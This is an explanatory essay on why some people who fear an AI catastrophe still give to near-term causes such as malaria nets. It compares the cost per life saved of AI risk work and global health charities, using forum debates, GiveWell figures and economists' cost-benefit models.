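# Expecting an AI catastrophe while prioritising near-term causes: the reasons, the objections and how common it is

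## What the combination is and why it looks inconsistent

Some people who think artificial intelligence may well kill nearly everyone, or permanently take control from humanity, still give their money or careers to malaria prevention, cash for poor households, climate work or campaigns for farm animals. Much of the written debate about this combination comes from effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund what does the most good per unit of money or time. Its members compare causes openly, and both AI risk and global health have large followings among them.

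*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), posted on the movement's online forum on 1 February 2025, is a clear example of the combination. ScienceMon wrote as a biologist in their thirties who works on cures for chronic lung diseases and has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give part of one's income to effective charities. ScienceMon reasoned that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) comes soon, then by 2040 they will either be dead or live in a world where nobody badly needs their help. Both prospects "push me to aggressively donate to global health in the near term". ScienceMon also admitted to having neither the technical skills nor the "policy conviction" to do anything about AI safety.

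Jackson Wagner, another forum member, had earlier written that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder to become convinced that AI is about to remake the world and respond by pouring money into fast-acting welfare programmes. When ScienceMon admitted feeling scolded, Wagner explained that he had meant very large foundations, and called donors to effective global health charities admirable. He then listed three options for someone at least 99 percent sure that AI will end in human extinction: fund technical research on making AI systems safe, fund attempts at a worldwide moratorium, or "accept death and donate to near-term global welfare charities". It is odd to find a global halt to AI and ordinary poverty relief on the same short list.

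### The belief

An *AI catastrophe* is an outcome in which AI kills nearly everyone or permanently takes control from humanity. A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they assign to such an outcome. Published estimates range from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts his at 25 percent.

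These people are not all estimating the probability of the same event. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, pointed out that the phrase can refer to death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, or death shortly after someone builds superintelligence, if anyone does. A commenter on King's post imagined two people who give estimates of 90 percent and 5 percent. Both expect humanity to lose control and neither is much worried about extermination, but only the first counts loss of control as doom.

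For someone choosing between causes, the timing, type and conditions of a predicted AI catastrophe matter more than its headline probability. If an 80 percent chance of extinction is spread over two centuries, a child saved from malaria by a bed net still has good prospects of a full life, but not if the same 80 percent falls within the next decade. Extinction would kill that child, whereas a permanent loss of human control might not. A probability that holds only if superintelligence arrives also has to be multiplied by the chance that it arrives. For example, a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, combined with a 40 percent chance that it arrives by some date, gives 20 percent.

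### Three senses of "neartermist"

A *near-term cause* is work that mainly benefits people or animals living now or soon. Effective altruists often call its supporters neartermists, a label that conflates at least three things: supporting certain causes, giving little weight to future people, and demanding strong evidence.

Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the large foundation Open Philanthropy, described the label as something of an accident in a 2021 podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. His colleagues first said "short-termism", in contrast to longtermism, and then "neartermism". After brainstorming and surveys, in which "evident impact" came about third, they settled on "global health and wellbeing". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said "neartermism" would be a reasonable name for the view that it is better to benefit people sooner,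 or that people alive now matter more than future generations. Berger replied that few people defend the preference for sooner and that he would not endorse it. He argued instead that a donor can save many lives, see what works and do more of it. For example, he said that funding for campaigns to free hens from cages grew more than tenfold because the early campaigns visibly succeeded.

Berger supports near-term causes and values the evidence behind them, but does not discount the future. Others combine these positions differently. In a reply to *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?* (david_reinstein, 2022), Neel Nanda wrote that he works on AI risk and cares a lot about harm to people alive today, and that their interests alone justify his work, given beliefs common in his field. People who prefer quick feedback can also work on AI, since, as Wiblin noted in the 80,000 Hours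 interview, researchers who try to fix faults in existing models soon find out whether the fix worked.

Time horizons don't divide longtermists from neartermists in the way the names suggest. Peter Wildeford observed in the thread under david_reinstein's post that "longtermists" who work on AI fear total doom within 15 years, while "neartermists" who fund deworming or charter cities (new cities with their own rules, meant to speed up growth) seek payoffs 20 to 50 years away.

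*Longtermism* has weaker and stronger forms. The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), defined it as the view that the welfare of future generations is *among* the main moral priorities of the present. Strong longtermism makes it the top priority. Someone can accept the weaker claim and fund malaria nets without contradiction. On an even weaker definition, which MacAskill credits to the philosopher Hilary Greaves and rejects as too broad, longtermism is only the view that an outcome has the same intrinsic value whenever it occurs. Someone could accept that and still think that nobody knows how to improve the far future.

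### Two positions that resemble it

Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can give to malaria prevention without inconsistency. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that the claim that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity is "very unlikely and speculative". She added that focusing on that claim takes attention from things that matter now. People often make these two points together, but only the first is about how likely a catastrophe is.

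The point about attention is known as the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of it from a *Nature* editorial, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others, and reconstructs it in steps. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at future systems. Its conclusion is that such talk distracts from harms that AI causes today, such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy.

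Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims weak. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.) Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that warnings caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the best-known public statement on AI extinction risk alongside the executives. These points leave the causal claims unproven but do not refute them.

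Little of this is relevant to the donor's problem, though. The distraction argument is about the effects of talking about extinction, and a person could accept it whatever their p(doom). It is a case for attention to the harms AI already causes, so it gives no particular support to deworming or hen welfare. The biologist who gives to global health need not think anyone should stop talking about extinction.

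### The apparent inconsistency

Some people neither doubt the danger from AI nor dismiss it as a distraction, yet still put their effort into other causes. The objection to them is that if everyone may die soon, preventing that seems to outrank everything else, since every other good depends on it.

The combination looks inconsistent even for a donor who cares only about people alive today. Alexander complained that effective altruists kept introducing AI risk through duties to people in the year 30,000, when they could have said that unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) "might kill you and everyone you know". Such a catastrophe would also kill the families who sleep under donated bed nets. Putting the present generation first is therefore a reason to work on AI risk, at least before comparing what donations to each cause would achieve.

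The objection rests on the size and likelihood of a disaster, but these don't determine how much good one more dollar spent against it would do. An extra dollar can do almost nothing about a disaster that is both enormous and probable. The objection leaves out *tractability*, which is how much a problem shrinks for a given amount of extra effort. The comparison between causes also has to be made at the margin, on the good that the *next* dollar or worker does, because that is all an individual donor controls.

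### The comparison

In its simplest form it takes two lines:

value of a dollar for AI risk = Δp × V

value of a near-term dollar = B × s

Here Δp is how much the dollar lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and V is the value the catastrophe would destroy. B is the benefit the near-term dollar would bring if no catastrophe came, and s is the average share of B that the donor expects to arrive, given the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a benefit arrives evenly over 40 years and there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies at the end of year ten. The first ten years provide a quarter of the benefit for certain, and the other thirty have a 50 percent chance of providing the rest, so s is 0.25 + 0.375, or 0.625. For a benefit that arrives entirely this year, s is close to 1.

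Alexander calculated in 2022 that cutting the chance of apocalypse by one in a million, with about seven billion lives at stake, would save 7,000 lives in expectation. Charities like those the evaluator GiveWell recommends would need about $30 million to save that many, or about $4,300 a life. Spending the $30 million on AI work would therefore save more lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by more than one in a million. Alexander thought it could probably do much better than that, but warned that nobody can reliably calculate numbers so small.

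p(doom) appears nowhere in this sum. A one-in-a-million cut saves the same 7,000 expected lives whether it takes the risk down from 90 percent or from 5 percent. What p(doom) does is set a ceiling: someone who puts the risk at 0.01 percent cannot think that any programme, however good, would lower it by a whole percentage point. A high p(doom) lifts the ceiling without saying how far a dollar reaches towards it.

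Being nearly certain of catastrophe can even reduce the amount by which a programme is expected to lower the risk. If a programme cuts the odds of catastrophe (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by one percent, whatever the starting point, the probability falls by about 0.25 percentage points from 50 percent, about 0.05 points from 5 percent, and only about 0.01 points from 99 percent. Real programmes need not work this way, and a treaty that stopped AI development outright could remove most of a very high risk at once. But the example shows that a higher risk of catastrophe does not always mean more value per dollar.

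The reason a person's p(doom) is high matters more than the number itself. One person may be at 90 percent because companies are racing and governments have not yet tried to stop them, in which case political work might achieve a lot. Another may be at 90 percent because he thinks that no one can control a superintelligence and that no government will prevent one. These two people should expect very different results from a donation, despite sharing a p(doom). A high p(doom) does not by itself favour near-term giving, because it also lowers s, greatly for slow benefits and hardly at all for fast ones. It can favour near-term giving only if it lowers the value of the AI dollar by more, or if it changes which near-term programme looks best.

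The result of this comparison depends on several factors. V may include only the eight billion people now alive or also the far larger number who might come after them, depending on whose lives the donor counts. Δp depends on how tractable the problem is, and could be tiny, or negative if work meant to make AI safe speeds up its arrival. An early catastrophe lowers both sides of the comparison, because it cuts off slow benefits and leaves AI work less time to have an effect. Someone who puts preventing suffering above creating happiness may value human survival less and relief for farm animals more. A donor may also be so uncertain about the long run that he sees no grounds for calling an act's distant effects good or bad, which removes most of what a longtermist includes in V. Even a donor who thinks a dollar does more when spent on AI may divide his giving, because returns fall as money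 comes in or because he wants to give several moral outlooks a share of the budget. Alexander suspected that most people who fund other causes are sharing out their budgets in this way, and haven't calculated that the other cause does more good.

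## Comparing the two causes by lives saved among people alive today

A donor who cares only about people alive today, and counts a child in Malawi the same as anyone else, could still conclude that AI work saves more lives per dollar than malaria nets, because eight billion lives are at stake. This is the hardest objection for people who expect a catastrophe and give to global health, because it is consistent with their moral outlook and depends only on the numbers.

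### The break-even

For this purpose V, the value a catastrophe would destroy, is simply the number of people alive, N. If nets save one life for every c dollars, then D dollars spent on nets save D / c lives, and the same sum spent on AI risk does equally well when

Δp × N = D / c, or Δp = D / (c × N)

In 2022 the usual figure for c, the cost of saving a life, was GiveWell's $4,500. At that figure, a billion dollars' worth of nets would save about 222,000 people, which is 0.0028% of the eight billion people alive, or about one in 36,000. A billion dollars of AI work would therefore save more people alive today, in expectation, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.0028 percentage points.

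Nets now cost more per life saved. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the figure at $5,500 for the funding GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024, which lowers the break-even to 0.0023 percentage points. Two of GiveWell's grants for malaria medication cost $3,549 and $9,499 per life, for break-evens of 0.0035 and 0.0013 points. GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 people, at roughly $4,300 each. The near-term side of the comparison is uncertain by a factor of two or three at most.

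Reversing the same calculation gives the value of a full percentage-point reduction in risk, which is $440 billion at $5,500 a life. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a lower cost per life in a 2021 newsletter and got $234 billion. He then asked whether that much money could cut total existential risk this century from 16 percent, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, to 15 percent. Todd thought it could, since the world was spending less than $300 million a year on the most important work.

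Nobody can observe whether a programme has reached the break-even, even though it looks easy to reach, because no test could distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 9.9977 percent risk. The formula also counts only deaths. If half of all AI catastrophes would leave people alive but powerless, a programme must cut total risk by twice as much to save the same number of lives, unless it mainly targets the lethal half.

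### A price for each cause

A 2022 comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum was an attempt to put all the main causes on this scale, counting only people alive at the time. It was meant to test a claim that had become popular on the forum, that everyone should put extinction risks first whether or not they care about future generations.

| Work | Calculation | Dollars per life saved |
|---|---|---|
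| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |
| Farm-animal welfare | ten times as effective as global health | $450 per human-life equivalent |
| AI risk | $3bn ÷ (8bn × 10% × 1%) | $375 |
| Engineered pandemics | $250bn ÷ (8bn × 3% × 1%) = $104,000, then cut about a hundredfold | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25bn ÷ (5bn × 40% × 1%) | $1,250 |
| A general fund against existential risk | $100m to $1bn ÷ (8bn × 0.01%) | $125 to $1,250 |

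The AI calculation began with an old 80,000 Hours estimate that spending another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1 percent. The estimate gave no duration, so the comparison's author assumed 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. The estimate also didn't specify whether 1 percent meant a percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk. The author chose the second, more cautious reading and took the existing risk to be 10 percent, again from Ord. The $3 billion would then reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.033 points per billion dollars, which is twelve times the break-even figure. Under the first reading, saving a life would have cost $37.50.

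The line assumes that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, however large the risk is, so the cost per life saved depends on p(doom). It is $75 if p(doom) is 50 percent and $3,750 if it is 1 percent. A donor with a high p(doom) who accepts this assumption has a much stronger reason to fund AI work than the table suggests. But the assumption is a strong one, and a donor whose p(doom) is high because they think safety work is hopeless would reject it.

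The estimates for the other two catastrophes are weaker still. For pandemics, the author started from a deliberately conservative published estimate that $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1 percent, which gives $104,000 a life. The author then supposed that an optimistic estimate might be ten to a hundred times better and used the hundredfold figure, partly because the same work would prevent deaths in smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, the author assumed that there was a 40 percent chance of a war this century, that a full-scale war would kill five billion people on average, and that the risk was as tractable as biorisk. But the author used a cost of $25 billion, a tenth of the original biorisk figure. Using the full $250 billion gives $12,500 a life, and then applying the same hundredfold discount as for pandemics gives about $120.

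On these numbers, a donor who chooses animal charities over AI risk gives up almost nothing. The $450 figure for animal work depends on how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a human life, but for anyone who accepts it, the difference from the AI risk figure is 20 percent, far less than the error in either. The objection from eight billion lives is therefore much stronger against donors to bed nets than against donors to hen welfare campaigns.

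### Why a twelvefold lead counted as a tie

In this table, saving a life through AI work costs a twelfth as much as saving one with nets, but the author described extinction risks and near-term causes as approximately equal in cost-effectiveness. The author used "approximately" to mean within a factor of ten to a hundred, and acknowledged that such a difference would be huge if the estimates were more reliable.

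The $4,500 estimate is based on randomised trials of nets and GiveWell's years of work on what nets cost and how well they reach people. The $375 estimate comes from multiplying guesses together, and moderate errors in two of them can eliminate AI work's advantage. For example, if 80,000 Hours overstated the effect by a factor of 3.5 and the true cost was also 3.5 times the estimate, AI work and nets would cost about the same per life saved.

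Uncertainty alone doesn't give a donor who goes by expected value a reason to treat an estimate of twelve as a one, though, because the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The reason to mark it down is a prior belief about how good such programmes usually are. Suppose a donor, before seeing any estimate, thought AI work about as effective as nets, give or take a factor of three, and regards the estimate of twelve as good to within a factor of ten. In powers of ten, these are errors of about 0.5 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate a weight of 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or 0.2, and the donor's middle guess becomes 12 to the power 0.2, about 1.6. The average is higher, about 2.8, because the possible values stretch further upwards than downwards. This donor should still lean towards AI, but by much less than the figure in the table would justify. A donor who started out thinking most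 attempts to avert AI catastrophe useless would end up favouring nets.

The author gave another reason to expect estimates to be too high. People who work on AI risk often estimate its tractability to be much higher than 80,000 Hours did, but they are the people who already found the case convincing, and believing their work is valuable helps them stay motivated.

For similar reasons, the author doubted Scott Alexander's remark that $30 million could probably cut the risk by much more than one in a million. A cut of one in a million for $30 million is equivalent to a cut of 0.01 percent for $3 billion. That is only three times the cost of the general fund's less ambitious target in the table, a difference well within the margin of error.

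### Challenges to the inputs

The general fund's figures drew the most damaging criticism. They came from a forum member, Linch, who had suggested a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percent cut in existential risk. A commenter pointed out that this was a proposed threshold for how much effective altruists should be willing to pay. Proposing that GiveWell support any charity that saves a life for $500 doesn't mean that such a charity exists. The commenter also thought that the threshold took future generations into account, which would make it unsuitable for a comparison meant to exclude them.

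Linch defended the comparison in part. The threshold reflected how much money longtermists had to spend, and Linch did not find it surprising that work chosen for its effect on extinction might also be a cheap way to save living people, because global health charities first had to meet a demanding standard of evidence, which rules out many options that might be better. But Linch also admitted that much of the number came from an afternoon's thought, and that some of the work it covered, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, would not stop most people from dying. The line is best left out, and the AI line does not depend on it.

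Luke Muehlhauser, who makes grants in AI governance at Open Philanthropy, thought the AI problem substantially less tractable than 80,000 Hours had estimated, given the projects available to fund. He also thought one might have to value future people for AI work to be more cost-effective than bed nets. Todd came to a similar view of the marginal dollar, saying that once returns fall as funding grows, a strict neartermist "could easily think" the Against Malaria Foundation more cost-effective. Both men regard extinction risk as a top priority, so neither had an obvious motive to play down the case for reducing it.

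Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, largely accepted the figures but did not find them decisive. He read them as showing that work on extinction risk was "merely 4-20X better" when future people are left out. He added that work against pandemics saves many lives even if no extinction-level pandemic comes. A donor who believed in a fourfold lead would have good reason to move money, so Moskovitz's remark makes sense only if the lead might not be real. That is a fair position on estimates like these.

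### When the catastrophe comes

Dividing by eight billion assumes that everyone alive today would still be alive when the catastrophe happened. Ord's 10 percent estimate covers a century, and by the end of it nearly all of them will have died of other causes. Those still alive will be old, so they would lose fewer years of life.

A simplified population shows how much the timing of a catastrophe matters. If every age from 0 to 80 is equally common and everyone dies at 80, the average person has 40 years left. After t years, a share (80 − t) / 80 of today's people will still be alive, with (80 − t) / 2 years left on average. A catastrophe at that point would therefore take ((80 − t) / 80)² as many years of life from today's people as one happening now. That is 77 percent after ten years, 56 percent after 20 and 25 percent after 40. If the danger is spread evenly over a century, the average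 is 27 percent.

At 27 percent, each life saved in the AI estimate amounts to about 11 years of life, at a cost of about $35 per year. Saving a young child from malaria who lives another 60 years costs $75 per year of life at GiveWell's 2022 price. AI work is therefore about twelve times as cost-effective per life saved, but only about twice as cost-effective per year of life. If all the danger falls ten years from now, it is still about six times as cost-effective per year of life.

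Short AI timelines therefore strengthen the objection on this point. They also mean the catastrophe would come within the lifetimes of the children saved by nets, which matters little if the risk is 10 percent but a great deal if it is 80 percent. A forum writer had earlier estimated that saving a year of life among existing people by reducing existential risk costs about $10,000, nearly 300 times the $35 here. The writer called this a good buy but thought it unlikely to be the best one.

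An opposing argument is that AI, if it goes well, might cure most diseases and greatly extend life, so that people alive today have far more than 40 years to lose. In one forum commenter's model, nearly all the value at stake for present people lies in very long lives after a successful transition to superintelligence. AI work is then worth far more than anything else, even if future people aren't counted. Another commenter replied that people don't value their own future in this way, since most would refuse a gamble that gave them a one-in-a-million chance of living ten million times as long and otherwise killed them at once. A donor who wants to help living people according to their own values should presumably respect that. But even a modest extension, say from 40 remaining years to 80, doubles the value of AI work.

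### What governments should pay

Economists have a separate method for deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk to people alive today, and by that method spending on AI risk is very well justified. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argued that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter.

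Their method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values small reductions in the risk of death at what people will pay for them. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the low end of its range.

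Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. This gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

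They list measures including vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, and project that these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They claim that together the measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They do not derive this figure, but ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit present evidence, and they consider it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

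Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent, which is well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, measured in years of life, goes to Americans already alive in 2025, close to the 77 percent in the toy population. If the cut is 0.5 points, which the two consider a better estimate, benefits exceed costs by more than five to one. With the department's main value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the ratio is above 20.

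The same programme saves fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets. Cutting the risk of an event that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. If the cut is 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life is about a fifteenth of the first amount and a third of the second, even though both include the foreign lives that the American calculation leaves out.

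But AI work may be the best part of the package. Of the $400 billion, Shulman and Thornley allot at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. That $10 billion alone would match nets if it accounted for 0.036 percentage points of the reduction, a little over a third of the minimum they claim for the whole package. They don't break the reduction down by risk, so we can't tell from their paper whether it does.

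### A model of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considered only AI. He noted that Covid-19 had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and that Americans responded by giving up about 4 percent of GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts put the risk from AI at 0.3 percent or higher. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

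The willingness to pay says nothing about what the money would achieve, so Jones built a model for that. One representative person has income y and decides how much of it, x, to spend on reducing the risk. The person maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u is the satisfaction from present consumption, β discounts the future, V here is the value of the person's own remaining life, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period. Spending lowers that chance according to

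δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

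With these inputs, Jones found that optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is halved to 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5 percent if the calculation also gives weight to one future generation the size of the present one. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones stood by the general message and said the United States should spend more than $310 billion a year.

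These percentages do not fit the model's own inputs. According to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP in the baseline reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That costs about $86,000 per person, but at $10 million a life the reduction is worth only $25,000. Spending the recommended 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $136,000 per person and removes a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as if it cost the same as one. When both are measured in years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and spending is worth its cost only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

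The error matters less for people with a high p(doom). Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected formula recommends spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. His conclusion that selfish people should pay heavily to reduce AI risk therefore holds at the survey's median, but not at the 1 percent he chose to be cautious.

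Other economists questioned the inputs. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, queried the figure for the effectiveness of spending and asked whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual, as the model requires. He also doubted that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for safety spending affect those decisions.

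In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looked at what the United States has paid to avoid extinction. She roughly estimates that it spent $3 billion, on generous assumptions, to halve the danger from asteroids, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. Voters may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths suggests, or they may have trouble judging very small probabilities. Chevalier also expects countries to leave the cost to one another, because one country's spending on AI safety protects the others too.

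### Two different tests

A government programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still spend far more per life saved than the best charities do. It passes if it saves lives for less than the government is prepared to pay. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* puts that limit at about $1 million per life for the British government, and the cost of saving a life through the charities GiveWell recommends at about $5,000.

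A cost-benefit analysis that counts only Americans values 340 million lives at $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion in total. Saving all eight billion people alive today at the current cost of saving a life with nets would take $44 trillion. The same cut in the risk of extinction is therefore worth almost eighty times as much in the American analysis as in a comparison with nets that counts everyone. Jones thinks spending $100 billion on AI risk is easy to justify. The American analysis would support that spending if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, but it would have to lower the risk by 0.23 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as the same money spent on nets.

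This doesn't make the governments' figures wrong, because they measure what citizens will pay for their own safety, and the money would rarely have gone to nets in Africa otherwise. A private donor can send money there, so the donor has to compare AI work with nets, which is a higher bar. Someone can consistently think that Washington should spend hundreds of billions on AI risk, vote for politicians who agree, and give their own money to the Against Malaria Foundation.

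Taken at face value, Jones's baseline even favours the nets. Spending a year of American GDP, around $31 trillion, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point and save 20 million people in expectation, at about $1.5 million each. The 2022 comparison put the cost at $375 per life, four thousand times less. Jones was guessing at the effect of enormous sums, and the first few million dollars may well save far more lives per dollar. Neither estimate is based on a measured effect of spending on AI risk, and which one is used determines whether AI work looks like a far better or a far worse buy than nets.

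However, donors can also fund efforts to persuade governments to pay for safety measures, which partly restores the objection because such efforts could move much larger public sums. If the measures listed by Shulman and Thornley save a life for $80,000, a donated dollar that moves fifteen public dollars into them saves about as many lives as a dollar spent on nets. At $16,000 a life, it needs to move only three. This assumes that the donation changes what the government does and that the public money would otherwise have saved few lives, which is plausible for much of the federal budget.

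## Doubts that work on AI risk makes a difference

To match malaria nets, a billion dollars of AI risk work has to lower the probability of extinction by only about 0.0023 percentage points. Some donors who fear AI doubt that the work can achieve even that. Some may think that nobody can solve the problem in the time left, so the money would achieve nothing. Others may think that some of the work helps but nobody can tell which, so most of the money would be wasted. Others may think that work meant to reduce the risk has increased it, in which case a donor would do better not to fund it.

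### A malaria donor's calculation

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who edits AI safety research gives his pledged 10 percent of income to the Against Malaria Foundation. He thinks the world should put more resources into AI safety, but doubts that funding it is the best use of his own donation.

For the size of the risk he relied on two people he trusted. MacAskill had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 3 percent, and Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, had put the chance that AI destroys the world at 7 percent. The donor settled on 6 percent and then added three factors of 10 percent each:

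- Measures exist that would cut the risk by a tenth, from 6 percent to 5.4 percent.
- There is a 10 percent chance that people can identify those measures.
- There is a 10 percent chance that people who have identified them can carry them out.

With eight billion lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 480,000

Saving 480,000 people with nets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $1.92 billion, so AI work is the better buy if the whole effort costs less than that. The donor had no estimate of the actual cost, but he found it "really, really rosy" to expect success at that price.

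He thought the last two factors were too generous. He doubted that the right measures could be found, because it may be impossible to give another agent a goal and have it pursue exactly what was meant, engineering rarely works on the first try, and he could not name a case where anyone had slowed a technology against strong economic pressure. He also doubted that the measures would be carried out, because governments and technology companies around the world would have to agree, and some places oppose even genetic changes to mosquitoes that would save many lives. Effective altruists had also spent a decade on the far simpler question of how good deworming is. He suspected that the movement selects for ambitious people who never call a problem insurmountable. Several commenters disagreed, saying that the effective altruists they knew were unusually pessimistic.

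The donor revised his figures after he posted them. He had first assumed that the measures would cut the risk by 1 percent of its size, but he forgot to multiply by that 1 percent and got 4.8 million lives. A commenter pointed out that the correct answer was 48,000. The donor then raised the cut to 10 percent, which gave 480,000. He also found that he had priced a life at $1,000 when he meant $4,000. His choice of charity stayed the same while the number of lives varied a hundredfold, so he probably based the choice on a general judgment that the problem is too hard, and the calculation only illustrated that judgment.

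The commenter who found the error also objected to the method. Splitting a claim into steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability can produce almost any answer, because people don't adjust their probabilities for the number of steps. Two steps at 10 percent each give one in 100. Someone who adds "funders will back it" and "governments will allow it", also at 10 percent each, gets one in 10,000 without learning anything about AI. The steps also depend on one another. People competent enough to find a measure that works are more likely than most to be able to carry it out.

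The commenter's other objection was that such confidence in failure requires a detailed model of the danger. The donor had defended a combined factor of about one in 10,000, and later called one in 1,000 about as plausible. He also thought there was a 94 percent chance that AI would do no such harm anyway. On his view, AI is probably not a problem, but if it is, almost nothing can be done. The commenter asked why there couldn't be a danger that leads to catastrophe by default but that 1,000 researchers could remove in ten years. Ruling that out would require knowing where the danger comes from, which is what people are most unsure about. The commenter put the factor nearer one in ten. Replacing all three of the donor's numbers with that one gives an expected 48 million lives saved and a maximum price of $192 billion.

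The donor based his numbers on the view that in many possible futures the problem never arises or solves itself, and that in many others humanity's course is already set. He thought it would be surprising to live in one of the few futures in between, where effort decides the outcome. But he conceded that he had been arguing against Yudkowsky's view of the difficulty while taking his odds from more moderate people. If the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, a 6 percent risk needs some other explanation, such as a good chance that nobody builds a superintelligence.

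### The success curve

People who expect a catastrophe do not have this difficulty, because for them a hard problem and a high risk go together. *List of arguments against working on AI safety* calls their version the "doomer" argument, that the situation is so bad that the work isn't worth doing. A model that people on both sides have used shows how much the case for working on AI weakens as the risk rises.

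If a catastrophe has probability p, its log-odds are the logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). As *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains, the logarithm stretches out probabilities near zero and one, where differences that look small can matter a great deal. Suppose that a given amount of work cuts the odds by a small fraction k, whatever the odds were to begin with. The probability of a catastrophe then falls by about

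k × p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is highest when p is 50 percent and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 100 percent. The last column of this table combines this product with the break-even figure for nets.

| p(doom) | p(1 − p) | Value of the same work compared with its value at 50% | Cut in the odds at which $1 billion matches nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.056 | 4.4 times lower | 0.04% |
| 50% | 0.25 | the same | 0.009% |
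| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 times lower | 0.025% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 times lower | 0.23% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 times lower | 2.3% |

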